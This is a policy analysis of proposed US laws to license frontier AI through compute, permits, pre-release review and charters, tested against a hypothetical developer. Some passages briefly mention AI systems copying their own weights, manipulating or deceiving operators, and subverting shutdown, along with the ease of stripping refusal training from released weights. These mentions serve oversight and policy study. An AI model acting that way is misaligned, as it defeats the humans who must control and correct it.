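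The center's draft uses the terms "high-performance AI chip" and "major AI hardware cluster" and lets the administrator change their technical thresholds as the technology changes. The forms would be routine for Nvidia or a large cloud provider, but a university that moved a few chips to another building could face criminal liability if it forgot to file the forms. The draft sets no minimum number of chips, which is hard to justify when a frontier model needs tens of thousands of them.

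The register would show officials who was accumulating enough chips to train a powerful model. If a company had 50,000 chips but no hardware permit, the agency would have reason to ask why. According to Chilson, the administrator could issue subpoenas, compel testimony and conduct raids, even in "proactive" investigations based on speculation.

Green-Lowe has also defended this kind of monitoring as preparation for a possible pause in AI development. In a 2025 appeal for donations, he pointed out that the government had no list of the country's data centers. If it decided to halt advanced AI research, it would first need at least several months to hire experts, agree on standards and find out who had the chips. He wanted the government to be able to impose a pause, but did not advocate one.

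A register of chip owners would miss companies that rent their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. If Northmere did the same, the chips it used would be listed under its cloud provider's name, and the agency would need the provider's customer records to find Northmere.

### Whether a supplier would have to refuse

The hardware permit would fill part of that gap. The agency would score an applicant's plan for checking and controlling its customers, so applicants would include cloud providers and data-center owners. They would need their own permit for machines used in high-concern AI.

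The draft's permit criteria mention "customer controls" but include no explicit general rule that cloud providers must turn away developers who lack a training permit. The agency could still create one by making refusal a condition of a provider's hardware permit. A provider under that condition would commit a felony if it knowingly rented chips to Northmere while Northmere lacked a training permit. The criteria for model weights, by contrast, explicitly include limiting access to people with proper permits.

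Chip sellers would have to file the form to record a sale, but the form would not be an application for approval. Nvidia could apparently sell Northmere 50,000 chips before Northmere had a permit to train anything, and the agency would learn of the sale from the register.

The draft fully meets the first condition for tying compute to a license and lets the agency meet the second for cloud providers. Microsoft's 2023 plan also called for licensing both developers and data centers, without an express duty to refuse customers. The center's version is closer to a working system because it includes a register, criteria for customer checks and criminal penalties. But a cautious or industry-friendly administrator could issue hardware permits for years without requiring providers to refuse anyone.

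### Emergency powers over hardware

The president could declare an emergency of up to a year over a national security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware, or impose a general moratorium. It could take any other action consistent with the law that the administrator considered necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk. Chilson reported that officials could also seize and destroy hardware, have guards remove people from a building, and take "full possession and control" of equipment. They could call on the FBI and federal marshals for help.

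These powers go well beyond the permit rules for compute suppliers. A data-center owner with a valid permit and a record of careful customer checks could still lose the use of its machines because the government feared a customer's model.

The administrator could also act before the president did. In *Reason*, Chilson wrote that the administrator alone could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months. In a letter to the editor, Green-Lowe accused him of inflating the figure, because the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. The two statements are compatible if an order can last up to six months but the president has to confirm it within the first two. Green-Lowe's correction still matters because it means an unelected official could not keep the industry closed for six months without the president's approval, although even two months is a long time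 for a data center that cost billions of dollars to stand idle.

The best argument for these powers is that without them, officials might lose days working out what they were allowed to do, or might overreact, for example by nationalizing all advanced AI over a minor threat. Green-Lowe thinks a plan written in advance makes a measured response more likely. He concedes that it would not help if an AI system gained power too fast for any government to react. The argument supports a specific list of powers better than the open-ended clause at the end, which still leaves the administrator to improvise.

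### Criticisms of the text and the center's replies

Chilson called the draft "shocking in its authoritarianism" and claimed that it would regulate everything "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe answered that the draft explicitly exempts benign systems such as weather models. Both overstated their case. The developer of a weather model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would normally have no duties under the draft. The developer of a larger one would not be exempt, but could use the fast track, filing a two-page form instead of a full application.

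A different problem with the fast track is that eligibility depends more on a product's purpose than on what the model can do. For instance, a company might predict supply and demand across an economy by training a model with broad knowledge of the world that could be put to other uses. The draft's list of eligible products also includes image generators, some of which can produce harmful material.

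Chilson had the stronger argument about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He objected that projects would have to identify and track all their users and make sure each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe replied that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the rules fairly, but neither point addresses user tracking.

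The draft forbids the agency to reject open-source models automatically and requires it to weigh the benefits of open development. But once Northmere had published its weights, it could not trace how people used the model, stop them from modifying it or shut it down. The agency would score all three abilities, so an open Tier 3 model would do badly however well Northmere had designed it. A plain ban would have been clearer if the center believed that such models were too dangerous to publish, and otherwise the criteria needed changing.

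The agency's wide discretion is a problem for every applicant. A company could spend heavily on preparations without knowing what score it needed, and an administration could use "reputation" to favor allies or punish critics. The center had reason to leave the requirements open, since nobody knows what precautions future models will need and companies could find ways around a fixed checklist. Still, the model law could have set some minimum standards for cybersecurity, testing and customer checks, and left the rest to the agency's judgment.

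The provisions for changing rules are more troubling. If the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a court could set the change aside only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded his authority. Loosening a rule would be harder than tightening it, which Chilson fairly called a one-way ratchet. The agency would also keep the fines and fees it collected. Chilson thought this would encourage it to impose more of them and give Congress less control over the agency's budget.

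Chilson also wrote that the draft tries to exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress cancel agency rules. This slightly overstates the exemption, because the administrator could put an urgent rule into effect without the usual waiting period, but Congress could still cancel it. A separate clause comes closer to what he described. The act normally stops an agency from reissuing a canceled rule in substantially the same form, but the draft would treat a rule as different if one important threshold or consequence had changed by at least 20%. If Congress canceled a rule that applied at 10^24 operations, the agency could then issue the same rule at 1.2 × 10^24.

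Some objections concerned the draft's legality. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning that the government would block speech before it was published. Every licensing proposal raises the question of whether courts would treat training or releasing a model as speech. Judges ordinarily strike down a part of a law that they find unconstitutional, but under this draft they were to "amend" it so that it reduced risk as far as the Constitution allowed. The center was trying to avoid a gap in enforcement that could prove catastrophic. However, opponents could attack any of the law's many novel provisions, and the failure of one could disrupt the others.

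### The 2025 revision

By the summer of 2024, the center was also asking Congress for less. In its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), it sought consensus on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, and acknowledged that major legislation was hard to pass in an election year.

In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a rewritten model law, the *Responsible AI Act of 2025*. It would exempt narrow AI systems and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would need independent auditors to confirm that it had adequate safeguards against a catastrophe. A smaller agency, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

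Green-Lowe described the new version as "more Republican-friendly", relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. His meetings with congressional staff had pushed him in this direction. When he raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staff gave him blank stares and soon ended the meeting, but they were willing to discuss mandatory audits.

The center also narrowed the hardware rules. Instead of requiring a form for every chip that changed hands, the revision would require reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. The largest data centers would have to meet minimum security standards and check their customers. The university with a few chips would no longer risk a criminal charge for a missing form. But officials would get slower and less complete information. They might not hear of a large sale to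 Northmere until the end of the quarter, and not everyone who later resold or moved the chips would have to report it.

The revision's most important change for compute was to replace permits for several stages of a project with a permit for deployment. The center's descriptions of the revision don't mention a permit to train. A cloud provider could still identify Northmere under the customer-check rules, but it couldn't ask for a training permit because Northmere wouldn't have one. The deployment permit is a true license, since the agency could block a model's release if an audit did not satisfy it. Like any license limited to release, it would do little about theft or internal use.

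Unlike a compute threshold, the spending floor would also weaken as chips improve. The same sum would buy more computation, so a developer could eventually build a very capable model for less than $1 billion and stay outside the law unless someone lowered the floor.

The revision kept the emergency powers but added compensation for innocent parties, such as a data-center owner whose machines the government took over. It also limited private lawsuits to groups of people who had together suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage from an AI disaster. The 2024 draft had much broader liability, which included punitive damages and in some cases applied to developers even if they had not been careless.

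The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) still described the revision as ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing, but also as "something like the minimum set of policies" that humanity needed. The center offered to let members of Congress use any part of the text, with or without credit. By its own count, it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years and persuaded three offices to change their own draft bills. No member of Congress sponsored either version of the model law.

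In his 2025 appeal, Green-Lowe warned that the center would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days. It had grown to ten employees only that January, after hiring some people too quickly and losing two founding members early on. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported around June 2025 that the center had shut down for lack of funding.

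## Review before release, with duties for chip sellers and clouds: the Romney group's bill

In April 2024, soon after the Center for AI Policy released its model law, four senators published a framework that also covered hardware, training and release. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. They wanted developers to get a license before releasing a frontier model, and suppliers to vet anyone who bought or rented a large amount of compute. In December the group, joined by Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill that replaced the license with a review and limited the customer checks to foreigners.

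### The April 2024 framework

The senators sent their framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group on April 16. At a hearing the previous September, Romney had said he was more terrified than hopeful about AI, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*. The framework addressed only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Senator Jack Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described these models as "still yet to be developed".

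The full text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), has separate duties for hardware, development and release. The hardware duties would fall on companies that sell or rent out a large amount of computing hardware for AI development. They would report large purchases or heavy use to an oversight body and ensure that "customers are known and vetted, particularly with respect to foreign persons". The word "particularly" implies that they would vet American customers too. The senators suggested defining "large" with a figure from President Biden's executive order, but they did not settle on one.

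The senators also did not say what a supplier should do about a customer who failed the vetting. They may have expected suppliers to refuse some customers, since vetting would otherwise have little purpose, but the text does not require this.

Developers would notify the oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model from theft and leaks. They would not need permission to train, but before release they would have to pass an evaluation and "obtain a license from the oversight entity." The license would have tiers. A low-risk model might get a license for open-source release, while a riskier one might get a license only for vetted customers or limited public use.

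This would be a true license, but a cloud provider could not use it to screen customers who wanted to train a model, because those customers would not yet have applied for it.

The senators left open who would issue the licenses. They considered a new interagency committee modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. They also considered the Department of Commerce, which already sets technical standards and enforces export controls, and the Department of Energy, which has experience with high-performance computing and classified information. The last option was a new agency, on the grounds that frontier models do not fit neatly into any existing agency's work.

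### The bill's office and the models it would oversee

Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on December 19, 2024. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The office would coordinate with eight other federal bodies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, each of which would have to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill combines two of the framework's options, a Commerce agency and an interagency committee.

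A Senate-confirmed under secretary with a background in national security would run the office. The bill lets the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. It doesn't reserve those posts for technical staff, although the Center for AI Policy wrote in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that the office would have a team of 50 technical experts. The bill also authorizes $50 million for the office, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

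The bill keeps the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations and still covers only general-purpose models and those designed for dangerous fields. It adds radiological threats, such as bombs that scatter radioactive material, to the framework's original four. A covered model must also be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this excludes unreleased models, even though the bill's main purpose is to review them. A court would probably read the phrase to include a model about to go on sale, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers a model that a company builds only for its own staff.

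Every two years, the secretary of commerce would recommend any changes to the definition, but only Congress could make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, had warned the senators about this kind of delay in its comments on the framework. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the compute, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

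The largest developers would still be covered, because their training runs keep growing. Smaller companies could reach the same dangerous abilities a few years later without crossing the threshold. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold, which would fix the delay but also let officials extend the law to many more companies without a vote in Congress.

### The take-home test

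Suppose Northmere has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. During development, it would have had to follow government standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, and tell the office how it had done so. Before release, it would run an evaluation designed by the office and send the results with a written notice. Senator Maggie Hassan's office called this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

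The test would measure how much the model adds to a baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create one of the five threats without access to any covered model. This is sensible because Northmere could not defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor's covered model was just as dangerous. However, people would still have access to models below the threshold, and as those improved, the baseline would rise and a new model would appear to add less risk.

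The larger problem is that Northmere would test its own model. In its comments on the framework, MIRI argued that AI companies should not evaluate themselves and called for outside audits of both safety and security, which the bill does not require. The office would score Northmere's results and could ask for more material, possibly including access to the model, but nobody outside the company would have to test it. Even an honest developer might miss something because, as MIRI pointed out, researchers do not know how to tell whether they have found everything a model can do.

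MIRI mainly asked for tests of whether a model might act against its developer's wishes, for example by copying its own weights to another computer or manipulating its operators. It wanted developers to start these tests during training, since such a model could do harm before release. The bill requires red-teaming during development, but it lets the office require tests only for the five threats. If Northmere found that its model had tried to copy itself, the office could not block the release for that reason unless it could show a cyber risk to national security.

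The restriction has some advantages. Testers can define help with a chemical weapon more precisely than "loss of control", a term that the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines broadly enough to cover ordinary faults. Officials would also find it harder to block a model for its politics. The office would study other risks and report on them to Congress every two years, but it could not act on what it found.

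### How the presumption of approval would work

Senator Maggie Hassan's office says the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval". The phrase does not appear in the text, but the bill creates such a presumption by banning the release of a model only if the under secretary has prohibited it. To prohibit a release, the under secretary would have to open a review, find that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security from one of the five threats, and notify the developer.

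The under secretary "may" review a model but does not have to. A review must end within 90 days after the under secretary accepts the developer's notice, and the developer must hear the result within another five days. If the office never opened a review, Northmere could go ahead without any document approving its model, whereas under a licensing law it would have to keep waiting. A shortage of staff would therefore let models through unexamined under this bill, rather than delay every applicant as it would under a licensing law.

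The senators compared the system to CFIUS. The comparison is reasonable because most foreign purchases can go ahead unless the government objects. But nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, whereas a purchase can in principle be undone.

For that reason, it matters whether Northmere would have to wait while the office reviewed its model. No provision expressly forbids Northmere from releasing the model the day after it files its notice, though the sponsors surely intended it to wait, and the bill calls the process a "pre-deployment review". FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024) reported that developers would have to give the office a 90-day window. The secretary of commerce could require the wait by regulation, because the bill allows rules on the timing of developers' duties. Without such a rule, Northmere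 could publish its weights during a review and make a later prohibition almost useless.

The 90-day review period begins when the under secretary accepts the notice, so an official could gain time by rejecting it as incomplete. The bill also does not specify what happens if a review runs late. Northmere would argue that the office had lost its power to prohibit the model, and the government would disagree.

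The presumption ends once the under secretary prohibits a model. Northmere would then need a favorable decision to release it, much as it would under a license. The company would receive an explanation and could then fix the problem and request a second review, which the office would have to prioritize and finish within 90 days. It could also appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Two reviews and an appeal could take more than nine months. The bill does not mention the courts, but the *Administrative Procedure Act* generally lets companies challenge final agency decisions there.

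Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. Developers or suppliers could be fined up to $1 million a day for other breaches. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes the same amount the minimum fine.

These penalties have a flaw similar to one in the Center for AI Policy's draft. If Northmere released its model without notifying the office, it would risk fines but not prison, because the model would not be a prohibited one. The office could not easily prohibit the model afterward, because the bill allows a first review only after the office receives a notice. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the notice requirement, but by then the model might be in wide use.

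### What compute suppliers would have to do

The owner of a large data center would have to report its location and the owner's name to the office. The rule covers groups of machines in one place with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach the model threshold in less than two weeks at full speed. The bill does not require owners to report how many chips they have, who rents them or what the customers are doing. The office would have a list of places where someone could train a frontier model, but Northmere would not be named on it if it rented its chips.

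Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to follow know-your-customer standards "when transacting with foreign persons" and report to the office on how they did so. The sponsors' summary mentions only cloud providers in describing these requirements, but the bill also covers sellers of chips and computers in certain export-control categories. The standards would include identifying and reporting customers or transactions that could pose national security risks. The bill does not require suppliers to turn such customers away, so a cloud provider could report a suspicious foreign company and continue to rent it chips unless another law, such as a sanctions rule, forbade it.

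The definition of "foreign person" also leaves an easy way around the checks, because it excludes any entity organized under American law and anyone in the United States. A foreign company could set up a subsidiary in Delaware and rent chips through it. The bill requires suppliers to collect ownership information from foreign customers, presumably to expose this kind of arrangement, but the subsidiary would not count as a foreign customer, so the provider would not have to ask who owned it.

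The bill therefore fails both parts of the test for tying compute to a license, because developers would need no permission to train and suppliers would have no duty to refuse them. Developers' duties would hardly interact with those of suppliers.

### What the senators gave up between April and December

| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Developer notifies the government first | No notice |
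| Release | License required, with tiers | Allowed unless the under secretary prohibits it |
| Large purchases or use of compute | Suppliers report them | No general report |
| Customer checks | Large customers, especially foreign ones | Foreign customers of any size |
| Data centers | No separate duty | Owners report name and location |

For a system based on compute, the lack of notice before training may matter as much as the loss of the license. Such notice would have let the government compare developers' filings with suppliers' reports. If Northmere's cloud provider had reported a huge order and Northmere had filed nothing, officials would have known to question Northmere. Under the bill, they might first hear of the model when Northmere had finished it and wanted to sell it, or never if the company kept it for internal use.

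The framework's license tiers were also useful because they would have allowed a limited release from the start. The bill lets the under secretary prohibit a release, but it does not mention approving a model for some users and not others. A model might be fairly safe on Northmere's own servers, where the company can watch for misuse, but dangerous as a download. MIRI explained in its comments that anyone with the weights can quickly and cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Under the bill, a reviewer would have to let such a model through or prohibit it and wait for Northmere to return with a narrower plan.

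The senators did not explain each change. Announcing the bill, Moran said they had received feedback from the technology industry, government and others. The Center for AI Policy called the presumption of approval and the 90-day limit "business-friendly", and thought the bill would add a great deal of security with little or no harm to innovation. It was probably right about innovation, since a developer with a safe model would ordinarily lose three months at most. Its claim about security is harder to accept when the evidence comes from developers testing their own models. The center also acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass in that Congress.

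Some of the bill's ideas returned in 2026. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that gives the government access to certain frontier models before release. Earlier drafts set the access period at 90 days, but the final order cut it to 30 and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Unlike the Romney group's bill, the Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

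### The privacy objection to customer checks

The most detailed privacy criticism of rules like these concerns a similar one that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained certain large AI models. In its comments, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, argued that a provider cannot identify its foreign customers without asking every customer for proof. CDT (2024) noted that few documents would prove a customer was not foreign, mainly a US passport or a green card, because foreign visitors can get driver's licenses. Providers would probably keep copies of these documents to show auditors, including those of journalists and dissidents.

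The proposed rule would have made providers keep foreign customers' names, payment details and internet addresses for two years after an account closed or was last used. CDT warned that storing this data would attract the kind of attackers the rule was meant to stop. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) added that governments could order providers to hand the data over.

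Both groups also saw a conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that generally bars these companies from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. CDT argued that a general emergency power could not override such a specific statute. This objection is weaker against the Romney group's bill, because Congress can change its own laws. But the bill never mentions the 1986 act, so a provider told to report a suspicious customer under one law could fear breaking the other, a problem that one sentence reconciling the two would have solved.

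Supporters of customer checks have a good answer to the separate worry that the government would learn companies' secrets. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that a provider already knows how much compute a customer has ordered, so it would not need to look at the customer's code or data. This would protect Northmere's trade secrets, but not the privacy of a dissident who had to upload a passport.

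The bill would require the know-your-customer standards to protect personal and proprietary information and to include rules on how suppliers retain it. The office would also need procedures to protect whatever suppliers sent in. The bill's definition of a US person includes anyone in the country, so a provider might be able to rely on a customer's location instead of asking for a passport, though customers who hide their location for safety could still have to show documents. But the bill leaves the content of the safeguards to the under secretary. It sets no limit on how long suppliers may keep the records and doesn't require suppliers to delete them.

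The checks would also apply to far too many people. The bill sets no minimum size for a cloud order, so a student in Kenya who rented one small server would have to go through them. An American company would be exempt even if it rented 50,000 chips. Under the framework, suppliers would have checked only large amounts of compute. A similar minimum in the bill would have exempted almost everyone the checks cover. It would have reduced security only slightly, as long as providers added up each customer's orders, because nobody can train a frontier model on a handful of chips.

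## A federal charter after a pause: the Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill would permanently ban some AI systems and immediately pause work on advanced AI. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Under the Romney group's bill, by contrast, a developer could have released a model unless an official stopped it.

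The sponsors announced the bill on September 3 with a short summary, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet available. They introduced the bill on September 23. At least one important definition changed in between, and some of the criticism is based on the announcement rather than the bill as introduced.

### What the bill would ban permanently

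The bill has two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would have to meet only one. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the first covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

The first definition used to be broader. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that was about as good as people at many kinds of work would have met that definition, but would not necessarily meet the new one. Under the new wording, a court would still have to decide which tasks count and whether to compare the system with an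 average person or an expert.

The ban also covers less capable systems, and this part would probably matter sooner. Del Schlangen explains in Reason that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

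Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits. The ban on deployment covers a company's internal use, which a review before public release would miss. Under the ban on possession, a developer could break the law just by storing a finished model's weights. Because the traits concern what a system can do, a model trained with relatively little compute could apparently be banned too.

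### The pause on advanced AI

The pause, by contrast, depends on compute. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills, and about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A data center just large enough to fall under the Romney bill's reporting rule could perform 10^25 operations in 28 hours at full theoretical speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would affect companies well behind the frontier.

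The pause would start as soon as the bill became law. If Northmere were halfway through training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at that point, it would presumably have to stop, though it might still owe its cloud provider rent for 50,000 chips. It could use some of those chips to run its existing models for customers, because the sponsors describe a pause on development, not on use. But the permanent ban would also apply to any existing model that had one of the precursor traits.

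The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take a long time, because the department would need money from Congress, a secretary confirmed by the Senate, and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The newest cabinet department, Homeland Security, opened within months of its founding law, but Congress built it largely out of existing agencies.

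"Fully staffed" is also a poor condition for ending a pause, because large agencies nearly always have vacancies. A president who wanted to keep the industry closed could leave posts empty, while one who wanted to reopen it quickly could plan a very small department and declare it full. A staff shortage under the Sanders-Casar bill would stop every developer, including those whose models posed little risk, whereas under the Romney group's bill it would let models through unexamined. Ending the pause by a fixed date unless Congress extended it would have limited this problem, though developers might then have tried to wait it out instead of helping to write good rules.

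### How a company would get and use a charter

A charter gives a company permission to operate in a line of business. National banks need one from a federal regulator, which can reject applicants whose plans or managers look unsound. The AI charter would also cover a company as a whole, while each of the Center for AI Policy's proposed permits would cover one model or one set of machines.

The charter would not be the only hurdle. The bill would have the department write rules under which companies submit plans before they develop a model and get final approval before they release it to the public, Roll Call reports. Northmere would therefore have to go through roughly these steps:

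1. It would apply to the department for a charter.
2. Before developing a new model, it would submit a plan.
3. The department would monitor the model for dangerous abilities, in the words of the sponsors' summary, "at all stages of the lifecycle".
4. Northmere would ask for final approval, and could not release the model to the public until it received it.

A charter that the department can refuse is a license in the strict sense, and because it covers building models, it is a license to train as well as to release. The approval in the last step is a second license. It is unclear whether the department would have to approve the plan in the second step. If it did, Northmere would need separate permission for every training run. If Northmere only had to file the plan, it could start a risky run under its charter before anyone had studied the plan. The department would have to settle this in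 its rules, along with the standards for granting a charter. The Center for AI Policy's first draft also left its agency a lot of discretion, but it at least specified what the agency would score.

An advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, from models. Removal is hard to verify because a model trained to refuse certain requests can still have the underlying ability, so an inspector would have to test for it.

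To monitor a model during training, officials would need access to the data center, or at least reliable reports from it. This is fairly simple when the developer owns the building. If Northmere rented its chips from a cloud provider, the department would also need authority over the provider and a way to inspect Northmere's work without seeing other customers' data. The sponsors' summary describes the monitoring but does not explain how it would work in a rented data center.

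The charter and the permanent ban also conflict in a more basic way. A charter would let Northmere build advanced AI, but not a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, deceive people or help with hacking. If nearly every frontier model has one of these traits, a charter would be useful mainly for specialized models or large models that were not very capable. The department could avoid this by interpreting the traits narrowly, but then the scope of the ban would depend on the officials in charge.

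### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

A person who broke the ban or the pause, or tried to get around either, could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. A company such as Google that only lost its AI charter would have to stop working on advanced AI but could keep selling advertising, whereas dissolution would end both businesses.

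In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compared these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill's penalties are severe enough that officials might hesitate to use them. If Northmere filed a misleading plan, a large fine or a suspended charter would be a more believable threat than dissolution, which would hurt thousands of innocent employees and customers. The sponsors' summary mentions no such lesser penalties.

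Reason points out that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. This is a problem for AI developers because they cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Suppose Northmere expected its new model to be honest, then found during testing that it could deceive its operators. Northmere would already have developed a forbidden system and would possess it. A prosecutor could argue that the company had been reckless because similar models had already shown the same trait. But a rule limited to intentional violations would be too weak, because a developer could avoid liability by not testing for the traits. One solution would be to protect developers who promptly reported a forbidden trait and handed the model over for inspection.

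### Whether suppliers and investors would be liable

The sponsors' summary lists no specific duties for cloud providers or chip sellers, such as checking customers' identities, reporting large training runs or refusing developers who lack a charter. Its only measure on hardware trade is a general commitment to export controls and other policies to prevent superintelligence abroad. Some suppliers could still be liable under the bill's broader rules.

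The ban on funding is the clearest case. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three rent computing power to the companies they invested in. If one of these developers built a system with a precursor trait, its investors might have funded a forbidden system. A cloud provider that supplied chips in exchange for shares, or at a large discount, could also be accused of funding it. A provider that charged the market price would have a much better defense, because the developer would be paying it.

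The ban on possession might apply to a provider that stored a forbidden model on its servers. The provider would probably argue that the customer possessed the model, just as someone who rents a storage unit possesses its contents. Recklessness would matter here too. Providers generally can't see what a customer's model can do, so a provider with no warning would be hard to convict. Its position would be weaker if it had read about the model's hacking abilities in the news and kept hosting it. Cautious providers might therefore start asking customers for test results, even without an explicit duty to.

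General criminal law would add some pressure on providers, because it punishes anyone who knowingly helps another person commit a federal crime. If Northmere told its provider that it had no charter and planned to train an advanced model anyway, the provider could be prosecuted for renting it the chips. But a provider that asked no questions would usually be safe from prosecution. A duty to refuse would instead require the provider to find out whether Northmere had a charter.

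Some cloud companies would also need a charter because the requirement covers companies that sell advanced AI as well as those that build it. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, sell access to other developers' models through their clouds. If its rules allowed it, the department could then threaten to withdraw the charter of any provider that served unchartered developers. Selling chips would not expose Nvidia to this threat, and a smaller provider that only rented out machines would not face it either.

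As its sponsors describe it, the bill meets the first condition for tying compute to a license but not the second. Northmere would need a charter before it could train an advanced model, but its cloud provider would have no stated duty to check for one. This gap would be easy to close because each charter would cover a whole company. The department could publish a list of charter holders, and a provider could look up a customer's name before accepting a large order. This would be much simpler than checking the Center for AI Policy's project-by-project permits, but the provider would learn less, since a charter would not show whether the department had reviewed the particular training run Northmere was about to start.

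### The March bill on data centers

Six months earlier, on March 25, 2026, Sanders had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which would restrict hardware without requiring licenses. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would stop companies from building new AI data centers or upgrading old ones until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries and companies not covered by laws that protect workers and protect people from AI's risks.

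The two bills would affect Northmere in nearly opposite ways. Under the March bill, it could rent 50,000 chips in an existing data center and train any model it liked, with no charter, plan or approval. But it could not get a new data center built, however careful its safety work was. Under the September bill, construction could continue, but Northmere could not use the new building to train an advanced model until the pause ended and it had a charter.

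A ban on construction is easier to enforce than a ban on training, because inspectors can see a building site more easily than a computation. It would also slow the industry down considerably. But developers would keep finding more efficient algorithms, so they could still build more capable models with the machines they had. Companies that already had a lot of compute would gain an advantage over newcomers. The ban would also hold back AI services that have little to do with the risks of frontier models, such as transcription or spam filtering, if they needed new capacity.

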